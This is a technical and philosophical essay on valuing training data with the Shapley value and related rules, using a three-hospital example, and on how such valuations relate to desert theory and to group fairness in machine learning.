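Efficiency requires that the whole gain go to the contributors, because they made it together. Symmetry requires equal rewards for equal contributions, so a hospital's name and reputation do not matter. Under the null player axiom, anyone who contributes nothing receives nothing, however hard they worked. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) proves that adding a null player leaves everyone else's Shapley value unchanged, so a hospital with worthless records cannot dilute the others' shares.

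Additivity is closer to a bookkeeping rule. If the hospitals use their records for two models, each hospital's total should be the same whether the accountants settle the models separately or together. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the same idea to single test cases. A record's value for predicting two patients should be the sum of its values for predicting each one.

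### Why the axioms leave only one rule

The proof starts with a simple kind of game, in which every coalition that contains all of a chosen coalition $T$ scores $c$ points and every other coalition scores nothing. Players outside $T$ are null players, so they get zero. Players in $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. By efficiency the shares add up to $c$, so each member of $T$ must get $c/|T|$.

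Every game is a sum of these simple games, one for each coalition, and additivity then fixes the shares in the whole. The hospitals' game breaks down like this:

- A alone contributes 20, B alone 20 and C alone 4.
- A and B together score 22 instead of 40, so their simple game has $c = -18$. This is the overlap between their patients.
- A and C together score 2 more than the sum of their separate scores, and so do B and C, so each of these pairs has $c = 2$.
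- The pieces so far add up to 30, and the full coalition scores 28, so the simple game for all three has $c = -2$.

A's share is 20 − 18/2 + 2/2 − 2/3 = 11.33, and B's is the same. C's share is 4 + 2/2 + 2/2 − 2/3 = 5.33.

C's share of 5.33 in the hospitals' game depends on additivity, the axiom of the four that looks least like a moral principle. No hospital is a null player and only A and B are symmetric, so the other three axioms allow any division that adds up to 28 and gives A and B equal shares, such as 10, 10 and 8.

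The same numbers come from a more intuitive formula. Imagine that the players join one at a time in a random order and that each gets the points it adds on arrival. The Shapley value is the average over all $n!$ orders,

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \bigr] ,$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in order $\pi$. Three hospitals can join in six orders:

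| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 22 | 4 |
| Average | 11.33 | 11.33 | 5.33 |

Each owner's value depends on which other owners contribute data. If B had never joined, A's value would be (20 + 22)/2 = 21 and C's would be (4 + 6)/2 = 5. Adding B nearly halves A's value and slightly raises C's. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) studies this dependence more generally by following one owner's value as the number of other owners grows. Ghorbani and Zou note that the values also depend on the learning algorithm and the performance score, which they consider desirable.

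The choice of players also affects the valuation. Suppose one record of a rare condition gains 10 points and more records of it add nothing. One hospital has one such record and another has nine. If the hospitals are the players, each gets 5 points. If the records are the players, each record gets 1 point, so the hospitals get 1 and 9. Lee and colleagues favour treating records as players. They extend Shapley's axioms to batches of data and prove that adding up the individual records' Shapley values is the only method that satisfies the extended set.

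### Why leave-one-out puts C first

The leave-one-out value is simpler. It is the drop in score when one contributor's data are removed from the full set, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. It equals 28 − 26 = 2 for A, 2 for B and 28 − 22 = 6 for C.

C ranks first because no other hospital can replace its records. A and B hold similar records, so the model loses little when only one of them leaves. If their records were identical, each would have a leave-one-out value of zero, even though losing both would badly damage the model. In the example, the model loses 24 points when both leave, but their leave-one-out values add up to only 4. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) reports the same pattern for payments to data sellers, which are higher under leave-one-out than under the Shapley value when sellers' data complement each other, and lower when their data are similar.

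Leave-one-out is a good guide to which hospital's departure would hurt most if the others stayed, but a poor way to divide credit, since its values add up to only 10 of the 28 points. The hospitals could scale the values up to total 28, which gives A and B 5.6 each and C 16.8, but Jia and colleagues prove that such scaling generally breaks additivity. Suppose the hospitals also train a second model, to which each hospital adds 10 points regardless of which others take part. If they divide the credit for each model separately, C gets 16.8 + 10 = 26.8. If they combine the two models, the leave-one-out values are 12, 12 and 16, the total to divide is 58, and C gets 23.2. C would therefore prefer to keep the models separate, while A and B would prefer to combine them.

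### How the idea reached machine learning

Data had prices before anyone applied the Shapley value to training sets. *What is my data worth?* (Jia, 2020) describes sellers who charge by the query, set prices based on attributes such as a dataset's age and credibility, or hold auctions. None of these prices depends directly on how much the data improve a particular model.

Two papers changed that in 2019. Jia and colleagues were building a system with one of the largest hospitals in the US, in which patients would submit parts of their medical records to a data market and analysts would pay to train models on them. They needed a way to pass the analysts' payments on to the patients. Ghorbani and Zou had similar aims and called their measure Data Shapley.

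Both papers had to limit the amount of computation. Valuing the data of three hospitals takes seven models, one for each coalition, but a set of 1,000 records has $2^{1000}$ subsets. The standard shortcut is to shuffle the records, add them one at a time, note each gain in the score, and average over many shuffles. Ghorbani and Zou also stop each pass early, once the score is close to that of the full dataset. Federated training needs further approximations, because each coalition would otherwise need its own training rounds.

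In one experiment, Ghorbani and Zou planted wrong labels in three datasets and inspected the records in order of value, starting with the lowest. Data Shapley found the wrong labels early in all three. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well with one type of model but was about as good as random inspection with the other two.

They also valued the data of 1,000 patients from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, for predicting breast cancer and skin cancer. Removing the most valuable patients first made the predictions worse, and removing the least valuable first made them better. They then estimated values for 2,000 new candidates from their features. Adding the candidates with the highest estimates improved the model more than adding candidates at random. But both cancers were hard to predict. Accuracy was 68.7% for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, where a coin toss would score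 50%.

In the result most relevant to hospitals, Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 UK health centres as the players. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, which they suspected was due to unusual patients rather than bad records. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the patients who developed colon cancer were not noticeably older than the others. A low value can therefore mean that a hospital's patients differ from those in the test set, as C's do.

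Jia and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the test set. They trained a model on a mixture of ordinary images and images altered to fool it. As the share of altered images in the test set rose, the altered training images became more valuable and the ordinary ones less so.

Symmetry, additivity and the null player condition do not determine the Shapley formula up to a constant factor, because leave-one-out also meets all three. Ghorbani and Zou wrongly state that these conditions do determine it and that leave-one-out does not meet them. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) repeat the uniqueness claim in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*. Efficiency excludes leave-one-out, so anyone who thinks efficiency is unimportant needs another reason to prefer the Shapley value.

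### Dropping efficiency: Banzhaf and Beta Shapley

Many researchers consider efficiency unimportant. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) argue that users of data values often care only about the ranking, for example when looking for bad records, and that multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Fan and colleagues make the same point about comparing clients. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) lists efficiency as a desirable extra, separate from the equity axioms.

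Without efficiency, the remaining axioms allow a whole family of rules called semivalues. This requires a slightly stronger null player axiom, under which a player who adds exactly $c$ points to every coalition gets $c$. Each semivalue has the form

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k \, \Delta_k(i) , \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1 ,$$

where $\Delta_k(i)$ is player $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of $k-1$ others. In the hospitals' game, A adds 20 points on average when it joins first, 12 when it joins second and 2 when it joins last. C adds 4, 6 and 6. Semivalues differ only in how they weight these three numbers.

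| Rule | Weights on joining first, second, last | A and B, each | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley with parameters (4, 1) | 10/15, 4/15, 1/15 | 16.67 | 4.67 | 38 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 11.33 | 5.33 | 28 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 28.5 |
| Beta Shapley with parameters (1, 4) | 1/15, 4/15, 10/15 | 5.87 | 5.87 | 17.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions to all coalitions of the others. A can join four coalitions (the empty one, B alone, C alone, and B with C), to which it adds 20, 2, 22 and 2 points, so its Banzhaf value is 11.5.

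C's rank depends entirely on the weights. It ranks below A under the Shapley value, ties with A under one version of Beta Shapley, and ranks above A under leave-one-out. The strict desirability axiom used in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) does not settle the order. It requires that player $i$ get more than player $j$ if $i$ improves at least one coalition more than $j$ would, and $j$ never improves one more than $i$ would. Neither A nor C meets this condition relative to the other, because A is worth more than C on its own (20 against 4) but adds less to B (2 against 6).

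Kwon and Zou give a statistical reason for favouring small coalitions. Adding one record to a large training set hardly changes the model, so random variation obscures the record's effect. They took sets of 200 records, flipped a tenth of the labels, and compared the average marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled records. The difference was clear in small coalitions and disappeared in coalitions of more than about 150.

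In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) examine how randomness in training affects data values. They computed the values of 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random choices during training. The average rank correlation between runs, which would be 1 if the order never changed, was about 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest "safety margin" of all semivalues, meaning that it tolerates the largest error in the scores before the order of two clearly different records can reverse.

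That argument matters for thousands of records but hardly matters for three hospitals. If each of the seven accuracy scores had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the error in a hospital's value would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points for leave-one-out, 0.67 for Shapley and 0.66 for Banzhaf.

Efficiency matters when hospitals want to divide a fixed sum. The Banzhaf values add up to 28.5 points, more than the 28 the model gained, and scaling them down would break additivity, as it does for leave-one-out. These hospitals therefore have a good reason to choose the Shapley value, but it doesn't apply to a hospital looking for bad labels in its own records.

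### Dropping symmetry: asymmetric Data Shapley

Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) keep efficiency but give up symmetry in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*. They object that symmetry ignores how the data came about, so someone who copies a dataset shares its value equally with its creator. In their method, the analyst sorts the players into ordered classes and averages each player's marginal contribution only over orders in which earlier classes join first. Each class then receives exactly the value it adds to the classes before it.

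If A and B founded the federation and C joined later, only two of the six orders remain, A-B-C and B-A-C, and the values for A, B and C are 11, 11 and 6. If C had been the founder, C would get 4, and A and B would get 12 each. If all three had joined separately in the order A, B, C, the values would be 20, 2 and 6. B would then get a tenth of A's credit for equally useful records, only because it joined second.

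The rule makes most sense when later data depend on earlier data. Zheng and colleagues describe a market in which many creators supply raw data and a packager cleans and refines them. The packager's work could not exist without the creators' data, so it is reasonable to credit the creators with the value of the raw data and the packager only with the improvement. The hospitals' records don't depend on one another. Unless the founders took a risk that deserves a reward, when a hospital joined is a weak reason for paying it more or less.

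### Contribution as a ground of desert

The axioms describe how to divide a gain by contribution, but they don't establish that contributions deserve a reward, which is a principle of desert. *Desert and Economic Interdependence* (Behrle) sets out the usual form of such principles, in which a subject deserves an object in virtue of some base. Here a hospital deserves a share of the credit because of what its records added. *Productive contributions and deserved market rewards* (Olsaretti, 2009) examines the best-known argument of this kind, that differences in market incomes are deserved because they reflect differences in contribution. *Fair Division by Contribution* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea into the theory of resource allocation. It interprets a person's entitlement as their expected marginal contribution to total welfare and uses the Shapley value as the benchmark.

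The economist Amartya Sen attacked the argument in 1982, in a review of a book by P. T. Bauer, who saw no obvious injustice in higher incomes for people who produce more. Bruenig (2014), in *Desert Theory, Rehashed*, quotes the central passage. Most production combines several people's resources, and Sen argues that it is generally impossible to tell who produced how much. Economists often credit each resource with its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. Sen accepts this as a guide to where extra resources should go, but not as a measure of who made what. In another passage, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), he says that the opposing view "confounds the marginal impact with total contribution".

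Leave-one-out is the hospitals' version of marginal product, and it leaves 18 of the 28 points unassigned. The Shapley value assigns all 28, but it doesn't refute Sen's argument. For example, the model may get a test patient right whenever it has learned from A's records or from B's. If it has learned from both, nobody can say which hospital's records are responsible. The Shapley value gives each hospital half the credit because of the symmetry axiom, not because of anything discovered about the model.

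Behrle partly defends contribution against Sen. If a factory makes one more chair when a certain worker is there, it does not follow that the worker made any particular chair. But the difference of one chair may still measure how important the worker was as a cause of the total. On this more modest view, A's 11.33 points summarize how much difference A's records make in various circumstances, and nobody has to identify which 11.33 points A produced.

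Behrle raises another objection. A hundred people build a magical house that multiplies any wheat put in it by a hundred. No single person's help is needed to build it. Afterwards, 99 of them bring one bushel each and the last brings ten. By marginal product, the last person deserves the value of 1,000 bushels and each of the others 100. Behrle finds this implausible because the others helped build the house that makes the last person's wheat so valuable, and their marginal products give them no credit for that help.

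The Shapley value does better in this case because it also counts coalitions too small to build the house. If building it takes any 99 of the hundred people, the last person gets about 127 bushels and the others about 109 each. If any ten people can build it, the last person gets about 920 and the others about 101 each, which is again close to their marginal products. So averaging over coalitions can give people credit for what they achieve only together, but the amount depends on how many people the task needs.

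It does not help with another part of Behrle's case, the principle that people can deserve something only on a basis that is about them. A's value fell from 21 to 11.33 when B joined, although A's records had not changed. Samuel Scheffler, defending John Rawls, makes a related argument that desert cannot be the foundation of distributive justice, because what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, whereas a just share of resources also depends on facts about others. Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, replies that desert has a holistic side too. The hospitals' values make most sense as comparisons. A has a claim to roughly twice what C gets, but not to a fixed 11.33 points of credit regardless of who else takes part.

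Other critics object that contribution is the wrong basis, or at least not the only one. One objection is that it ignores effort. Suppose C's staff spend half an hour on each of their 1,000 records because many of their patients need an interpreter, while A's staff spend five minutes on each of 4,500. C has put in 500 hours and A 375, yet A's value is twice as high. Behrle lists many writers, including Frank Knight, Friedrich Hayek and Rawls, who have pointed out that people do not control how much they contribute. Most defenders of contribution answer that people can deserve more because of advantages they did not choose. A more practical answer is that rewarding effort alone would mean paying for useless data, and that hours are hard to check. Hospitals that find both sides persuasive can first reimburse the cost of collecting the records, then divide the rest by contribution.

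Sen adds that owning something productive is different from being productive. Hospitals hold the records, but patients and staff produced them, so a hospital's claim rests partly on ownership. Jia and colleagues' data market avoids some of this difficulty by paying the patients.

Need is another consideration. In an exchange of letters with Bauer in The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Sen complained that Bauer would not consider moral approaches based on anything other than production. C gets 19% of the credit under the Shapley value. If C is also the poorest hospital and would spend the money on patients who would otherwise go untreated, that is a reason to give it more, but none of the axioms accounts for need. Defenders of contribution can reply that contribution is one claim among several. The hospitals could set aside part of the proceeds for need and divide the rest by Shapley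 values, although the Shapley payments would then no longer add up to the total, as the efficiency axiom requires.

The axioms also leave out consent. Records have the same value whether a hospital used them without its patients' permission or the patients freely offered them, and paying for them afterwards does not make unauthorized use acceptable. The natural reply is that consent decides which records may enter the game, before anyone values them.

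Consent can also justify the shares in a different way. If the hospitals agree beforehand to divide credit by Shapley values, the agreement entitles each to its share, even if the formula doesn't show who made what. Behrle, like other philosophers, distinguishes this kind of institutional entitlement from desert. Basing the shares on entitlement avoids Sen's objection, but an agreement is only as fair as the conditions under which the parties made it. C can gain only 4 points by training alone, compared with 20 for A or B, so it may have to accept whatever rule the larger hospitals prefer.

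## Why a fair valuation of data does not give group fairness, and the reverse

Suppose the hospitals divide the credit for their model by exact Shapley values, which gives A and B 11.33 points each and C 5.33. A minority patient whose illness the model missed gains nothing from this, because the model makes the same predictions whoever gets the credit. Conversely, a model can treat both groups of patients alike while the hospitals split the proceeds without regard to what each supplied.

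### Claims of patients and claims of hospitals

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness helps explain what the two demands have in common. It covers cases where several people have claims to some good, meaning that someone owes it to them in particular. Fairness then means satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. Sune Holm argues in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) that several group measures that conflict mathematically all apply this idea but differ over what gives a person a claim. Equal opportunity, for example, fits the view that all ill patients have an equal claim to be flagged.

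Contribution fairness has the same form, with other claimants and another good:

| | Group fairness | Fair valuation of data |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the claim | Decision subjects, here the patients | Contributors, here the hospitals |
| What they have a claim to | A flag, or a low risk of error | A share of the credit or pay |
| What gives them the claim | Illness, or simply being a patient, depending on the measure | What their data added to the model's score |
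| What a checker compares | Rates in one protected group with rates in another | Each contributor's share with its marginal contributions |
| Whether a sensitive attribute appears | Always | Only if someone builds it into the utility function |

Neither demand fits Broome's theory perfectly. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi (2023) object to Holm that Broome's principle requires equal chances for actual individuals, whereas the group measures only fix ratios in a population. The model in the earlier example flagged 80% of ill patients in each group, but an ill patient whose record looks like a healthy person's may have had no chance of being flagged. *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* accepts that Holm's application of Broome's theory appears fatally flawed and tries to rescue the central idea.

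The Shapley value conflicts with proportionality in a different way. If a hospital's claim were measured by the score it could reach alone (20, 20 and 4 points for A, B and C), proportional shares of the 28 points would be 12.73 each for A and B and 2.55 for C. The Shapley value gives C twice as much, because C adds more points when it joins the other hospitals than it can score alone. In *How to be fairer*, Heilmann and Wintein (2015) argue that Broome's notion of a claim is too restrictive and that game theory can repair this. *Fairness and Fair Division* describes a wider split between philosophers, who have built on Broome's notion of a claim, and economists, who have built on claims problems and cooperative games.

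The two demands also differ on whether they allow waste. *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses Broome's remark that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all receive the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Similarly, a model that flags nobody satisfies equal opportunity. But the efficiency axiom doesn't allow a valuation to give out no credit, because the shares must add up to all 28 points.

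Broome's theory also requires measuring how strong each claim is. For indivisible goods, Broome recommends lotteries weighted by the strength of claims. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness*, argue that this is a serious problem because nobody can calculate the weights. The Shapley value supplies numbers, but only after someone has chosen a utility function.

### Symmetry is closer to individual fairness

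According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some writers treat algorithmic fairness as a comparative concept. The comparison can be between persons or between groups. The symmetry axiom compares individual contributors, much as individual fairness compares individual patients.

The resemblance goes further than the axiom itself. For any two players $i$ and $j$, the Shapley formula gives

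$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i,j} w_S \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) \bigr] ,$$

where the sum runs over coalitions without either player and the weights $w_S$ are positive and add up to one. The gap between two players' values is therefore an average, and it cannot exceed the largest difference they make to any one coalition. If that largest difference serves as the distance $d$ between two contributors, the Shapley value obeys the rule of individual fairness that treatment may differ by no more than $d$.

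For A and C there are two such coalitions. A scores 16 points more than C when each is alone, and 4 points less when each joins B. Each coalition has a weight of one half, so A's value exceeds C's by (16 − 4)/2 = 6 points.

Here "similar" means similarly useful for the chosen test, which may have nothing to do with who the patients are. Two hospitals could be interchangeable in this sense even if one treats only minority patients and the other treats none.

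### Exact Shapley payments with any group gap

The axioms constrain how the utility is divided among the contributors, whatever that utility measures. If two sets of models have the same accuracy scores, the Shapley values are the same, even if one set treats the groups very differently.

The hospitals' test set had equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and the full model gained 28 points over 50%, so it was right for 78% of them. Suppose the test set has 1,000 patients, 10% of them from the minority. These two models both fit:

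| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill majority patients flagged | 351 of 450 (78%) | 369 of 450 (82%) |
| Ill minority patients flagged | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Healthy patients cleared | 390 of 500 | 390 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 40 points |

If the other six coalitions keep their earlier scores, A, B and C get 11.33, 11.33 and 5.33 points with either model, and all four axioms hold exactly in both cases. The gap could be as large as 100 points, because a model that flagged all 450 ill majority patients and none of the 50 ill minority patients would still reach 78% accuracy if it cleared 330 of the 500 healthy patients.

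Approximating the Shapley values better or auditing the payments more carefully would not help, because the calculation never uses the information that distinguishes the two models. An auditor can certify the Shapley values without learning whether minority patients get worse predictions.

### A model without a gap and a wrong payment

For the other direction, suppose that model 1, which has no gap in true positive rates, also has equal false positive rates across groups. Hospital D then joins with records that change nothing, so every coalition scores the same with or without them, and the model is exactly as fair to patients as before.

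If the four hospitals split the 28 points equally, each gets 7. The null player axiom requires that D get 0 and that A, B and C keep 11.33, 11.33 and 5.33. The equal split takes 4.33 points each from A and B, and gives 1.67 to C and 7 to D. No group fairness measure can detect this, because they all use the model's decisions as input, not the payments.

Not everyone would call the equal split wrong. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked impartial observers to divide money among people whose joint earnings depended on who worked with whom. A mixture of equal split and Shapley value described the observers' choices well. Weighting the two equally would give D 3.5 points, C 6.17, and A and B 9.17 each. Many people may therefore feel that D deserves something for taking part. That is a dispute about contribution fairness, and a model's error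 rates have no bearing on it.

### When the protected groups are the players

*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) seems to contradict all this, because it shows that group fairness and equal Shapley values are equivalent when there are two groups, such as men and women. The players are the groups themselves, and a coalition's score is a classifier's performance on the people in it. The empty coalition gets the score of a random classifier.

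This follows from the formula for the difference between two Shapley values. With two players, the only coalition that excludes both is the empty one, so $\phi_1 - \phi_2 = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$. The Shapley values are therefore equal exactly when the classifier performs equally well on both groups. In an earlier example, the hospitals' model flagged 79% of ill majority patients and 65% of ill minority patients, so the two groups' Shapley values in this game would differ by 14 points.

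This game explains a finished model's performance, and its players are the people the model is tested on. In data valuation, the players are the people or organisations that supplied training data, and each coalition is scored by training a new model on its data. The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't show what any hospital's records are worth. A hospital that divided its proceeds this way would pay its test patients according to how easy they were to diagnose.

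### Test sets decide whose accuracy counts

Group concerns can enter data valuation through the utility function, and they do so even when nobody intends it. Accuracy is an average over test patients, so by additivity a contributor's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the single patients. If 90% of test patients belong to the majority, this becomes

$$\phi_i = 0.9\,\phi_i^{\text{maj}} + 0.1\,\phi_i^{\text{min}} ,$$

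where $\phi_i^{\text{maj}}$ and $\phi_i^{\text{min}}$ are the contributor's values for accuracy on each group separately.

Suppose one dataset is worth 8 points for the majority and nothing for the minority, while another is worth 1 point for the majority and 10 for the minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Value, 90% majority test set | Value, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 8 | 0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
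| Second dataset | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

With the 90% test set, the dataset that helps the majority is valued almost four times as highly as the other dataset, but with equal weights it is valued less. Both valuations satisfy every axiom.

Either weighting can be defended, since a test set that mirrors the patient population counts every patient equally, while equal weights count every group equally. But equal weights make the values noisier, because each minority patient then counts nine times as much as each majority patient and a few lucky predictions can change the result. The hospitals could reduce the noise by testing on more minority patients. Either way, they should report the composition of the test set alongside the values, because readers cannot otherwise tell which patients' accuracy determined the payments.

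With equal weights, the valuation still does not measure group fairness. The dataset that helps only the majority has a value of 4.0 points, even though it would widen the gap between the groups.

### Paying for a narrower gap

The hospitals could instead define utility as how much a coalition reduces the gap in true positive rates. Suppose the gap is 20 points for a model trained by A, B or C alone, or by A and B together, and 8 points when C trains with A, B or both. The utility is then 12 points for each coalition that contains C and at least one other hospital, and 0 for the rest.

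C adds 12 points whenever it joins second or last, which happens in four of the six orders, so its value is 8. A adds 12 only when C joins first and A second, which happens in one order, so A's value is 2, and B's is the same. This reverses the ranking by accuracy, which put A and B well ahead of C, even though the data is the same and only the measure used to value it has changed.

One problem with this utility is its starting point. The calculation above compares every model with a gap of 20 points, but an untrained model that flags nobody has no gap. If the hospitals used that zero gap as the empty coalition's score, every trained model would start with a penalty, and the values would become −4.67 for A and B and 1.33 for C. The ranking would stay the same, but A and B would owe money.

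The other problem is levelling down. A dataset that narrows the gap by lowering the majority's true positive rate receives the same value as one that narrows it by the same amount by raising the minority's.

### FairShap and values for single records

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023) applied this idea to individual training records in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*. Their method, FairShap, was an early attempt to use Shapley values for group fairness. It first computes a table with a row for each training record and a column for each reference patient. Each entry is the record's Shapley value for classifying that patient correctly.

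These entries would be too expensive to compute for most models, so FairShap uses a shortcut that is exact for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar past cases. It sorts the $N$ training records from nearest to farthest. The farthest one gets $1/N$ if its label matches the patient's and 0 if not. Moving inwards, each record gets the value of the next one out, plus or minus a correction if their labels differ:

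$$\Phi_i = \Phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{\max(k, i)} ,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if record $i$ has the patient's label and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of neighbours that the classifier consults. Take an ill patient, three records that are ill, healthy and ill in order of distance, and $k = 1$. The farthest record gets 1/3, the healthy one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. They add up to 1, because the classifier gets this patient right.

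A record's value for accuracy is the average of its row over all reference patients. Its value for one group's true positive rate is the average over the ill patients in that group, and its value for equal opportunity is the difference between the two groups' averages. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver then give records with higher values more weight in training.

They tested this with a standard classifier on three datasets, with 50 random splits each. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, in points, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

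| Dataset and attribute | No weights | Weights from accuracy values | Weights from equal-opportunity values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 45.1 (80.3%) | 45.2 (80.4%) | 0.2 (79.0%) |
| Adult, race | 16.4 (80.3%) | 16.1 (80.3%) | 0.9 (80.2%) |
| COMPAS, sex | 15.8 (66.6%) | 15.6 (66.7%) | 1.3 (66.1%) |
| COMPAS, race | 18.4 (66.3%) | 18.4 (66.3%) | 2.7 (65.0%) |
| German credit, sex | 10.7 (69.7%) | 9.7 (70.0%) | 2.9 (68.3%) |
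| German credit, age | 22.4 (70.4%) | 19.3 (70.6%) | 2.4 (68.5%) |

Data values based on accuracy left the gaps almost unchanged in most rows, as expected from the argument above. Values based on equal opportunity nearly closed them. However, an older, much simpler method, which gives the same weight to all records with the same group and label, also reduced the gap by sex on Adult to 0.2 points at the same accuracy. The evidence that fairness requires a value for each record is therefore weak.

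In the German credit results by age, accuracy fell by only two points, but macro-F1, a score that counts good and bad credit risks equally, fell from 0.52 to 0.37. About 70% of the people in these data are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have an accuracy of 70%, no gap between age groups, and a macro-F1 of 0.41. By macro-F1, the fairer model therefore did worse than a model that makes no distinction between applicants.

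FairShap's values for equalized odds also have a weakness, because they use the average of the signed differences in true and false positive rates, and these differences can cancel. If one group's true positive rate is 10 points higher and its false positive rate is 10 points lower, the average is zero, although the model is more accurate for that group on both rates. The usual measure would be 10 points.

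In a further experiment, a model identified the sex of people in photographs. The training set was biased, and the reference set was smaller and more balanced. Without weights, the model recognised 90% of men and 64% of women, a gap of 26 points. Weighting by accuracy values alone narrowed the gap to 9 points, and weighting by values for equal opportunity narrowed it to 3. Accuracy rose in both cases. So accuracy values can reduce a gap when the reference set is balanced, which fits the arithmetic of test-set weights. However, the model was predicting the group itself, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

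### When accuracy values choose the training data

Data values don't change the model if they are used only to set payments. But developers also use them to discard low-valued records, and then the valuation affects the people the model is used to judge.

Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, studied this on nine public tabular datasets. They deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries in one or two columns, following three patterns of missing data, and repaired each table in 12 ways, such as dropping incomplete rows or filling in the column's average. They valued the training records with leave-one-out and two approximations of Data Shapley, one that samples random orders and one that takes a single training step per record. All the valuations used accuracy as the utility.

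The values were unstable across different ways of repairing missing data. On a dataset about contraceptive choices, dropping the affected columns and filling the blanks with a statistical model gave rankings of the same records with a correlation of only 0.32. On a diabetes dataset, the leave-one-out rankings from different repairs were mostly negatively correlated with one another. The choice of repair also changed the values of records with no missing entries.

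The part of the study about underrepresented groups used only four of the datasets. The most detailed results are for German credit, with 800 training records and 200 test records. Naggita and LaChance kept the 80% of records with the highest values and retrained the model, under all 108 combinations of missing data and repair. Counting the entries in their tables gives this:

| Outcome after keeping the top-valued 80% | Sampled orders | Single training steps |
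|---|---|---|
| Fewer women relative to men | 108 of 108 | 108 of 108 |
| Narrower equalized-odds gap by sex | 9 of 108 | 6 of 108 |
| Less balance between age groups | 0 of 108 | 0 of 108 |
| Narrower equalized-odds gap by age | 73 of 108 | 4 of 108 |

Discarding low-valued records always removed women disproportionately and usually widened the gap between the sexes. But with sampled orders, the gap by age narrowed in about two thirds of the conditions. Naggita and LaChance conclude that such selection typically does not improve fairness. That is right overall, but in the table the effect depends on the attribute and the approximation method.

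These 108 conditions are variations on one small dataset, so they carry far less information than 108 separate experiments would. When the repair dropped the affected columns, the missing-data pattern made no difference, and nine conditions gave the same result. Error rates for subgroups of 200 people are also very uncertain. The study is good evidence that accuracy values can undervalue records from a smaller group, but weak evidence about how often they do.

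In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of the runs succeeded, and both approximations gave the failed runs lower values. The likely cause is that rare cases are also rare in the test set, so records that help to recognise them receive low values. A variant that scores each class separately mostly removed this difference, but Naggita and LaChance found that it can still produce unequal values across other attributes.

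Their remedy is a "DValCard", a short document published with any set of data values. It lists the valuation method, the learning algorithm, the performance measure, the test data, the preprocessing steps and which records the developer kept or discarded. For the hospitals, the most useful entry would be the share of minority patients before and after any selection.

### Ranking hospitals by accuracy and by fairness

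The evidence about whole clients is more limited. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, measured how much each client in simulated federations contributed to several qualities of the shared model, including accuracy and demographic parity. He split the data among 4 or 20 clients, either evenly or so that each client's data differed, trained each model for ten rounds and repeated each experiment five times. He estimated the contributions with a fast approximation of the Shapley value and used leave-one-out as a check.

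On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the correlations between clients' Shapley rankings for accuracy and for demographic parity were −0.15 and −0.16 with 4 clients, and 0.00 and −0.04 with 20. They would be near 1 if the same clients were good for both. Pejo concludes that no single measure is adequate for evaluating and rewarding clients.

The figures for 4 clients support almost no conclusion. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of four clients has a standard deviation of 0.58, and averaging five runs only reduces this to about 0.26. A correlation of −0.16 is therefore consistent with no relation or with a moderate one in either direction. With 20 clients the standard deviation is about 0.10, which is small enough to rule out a strong relation between the measured scores.

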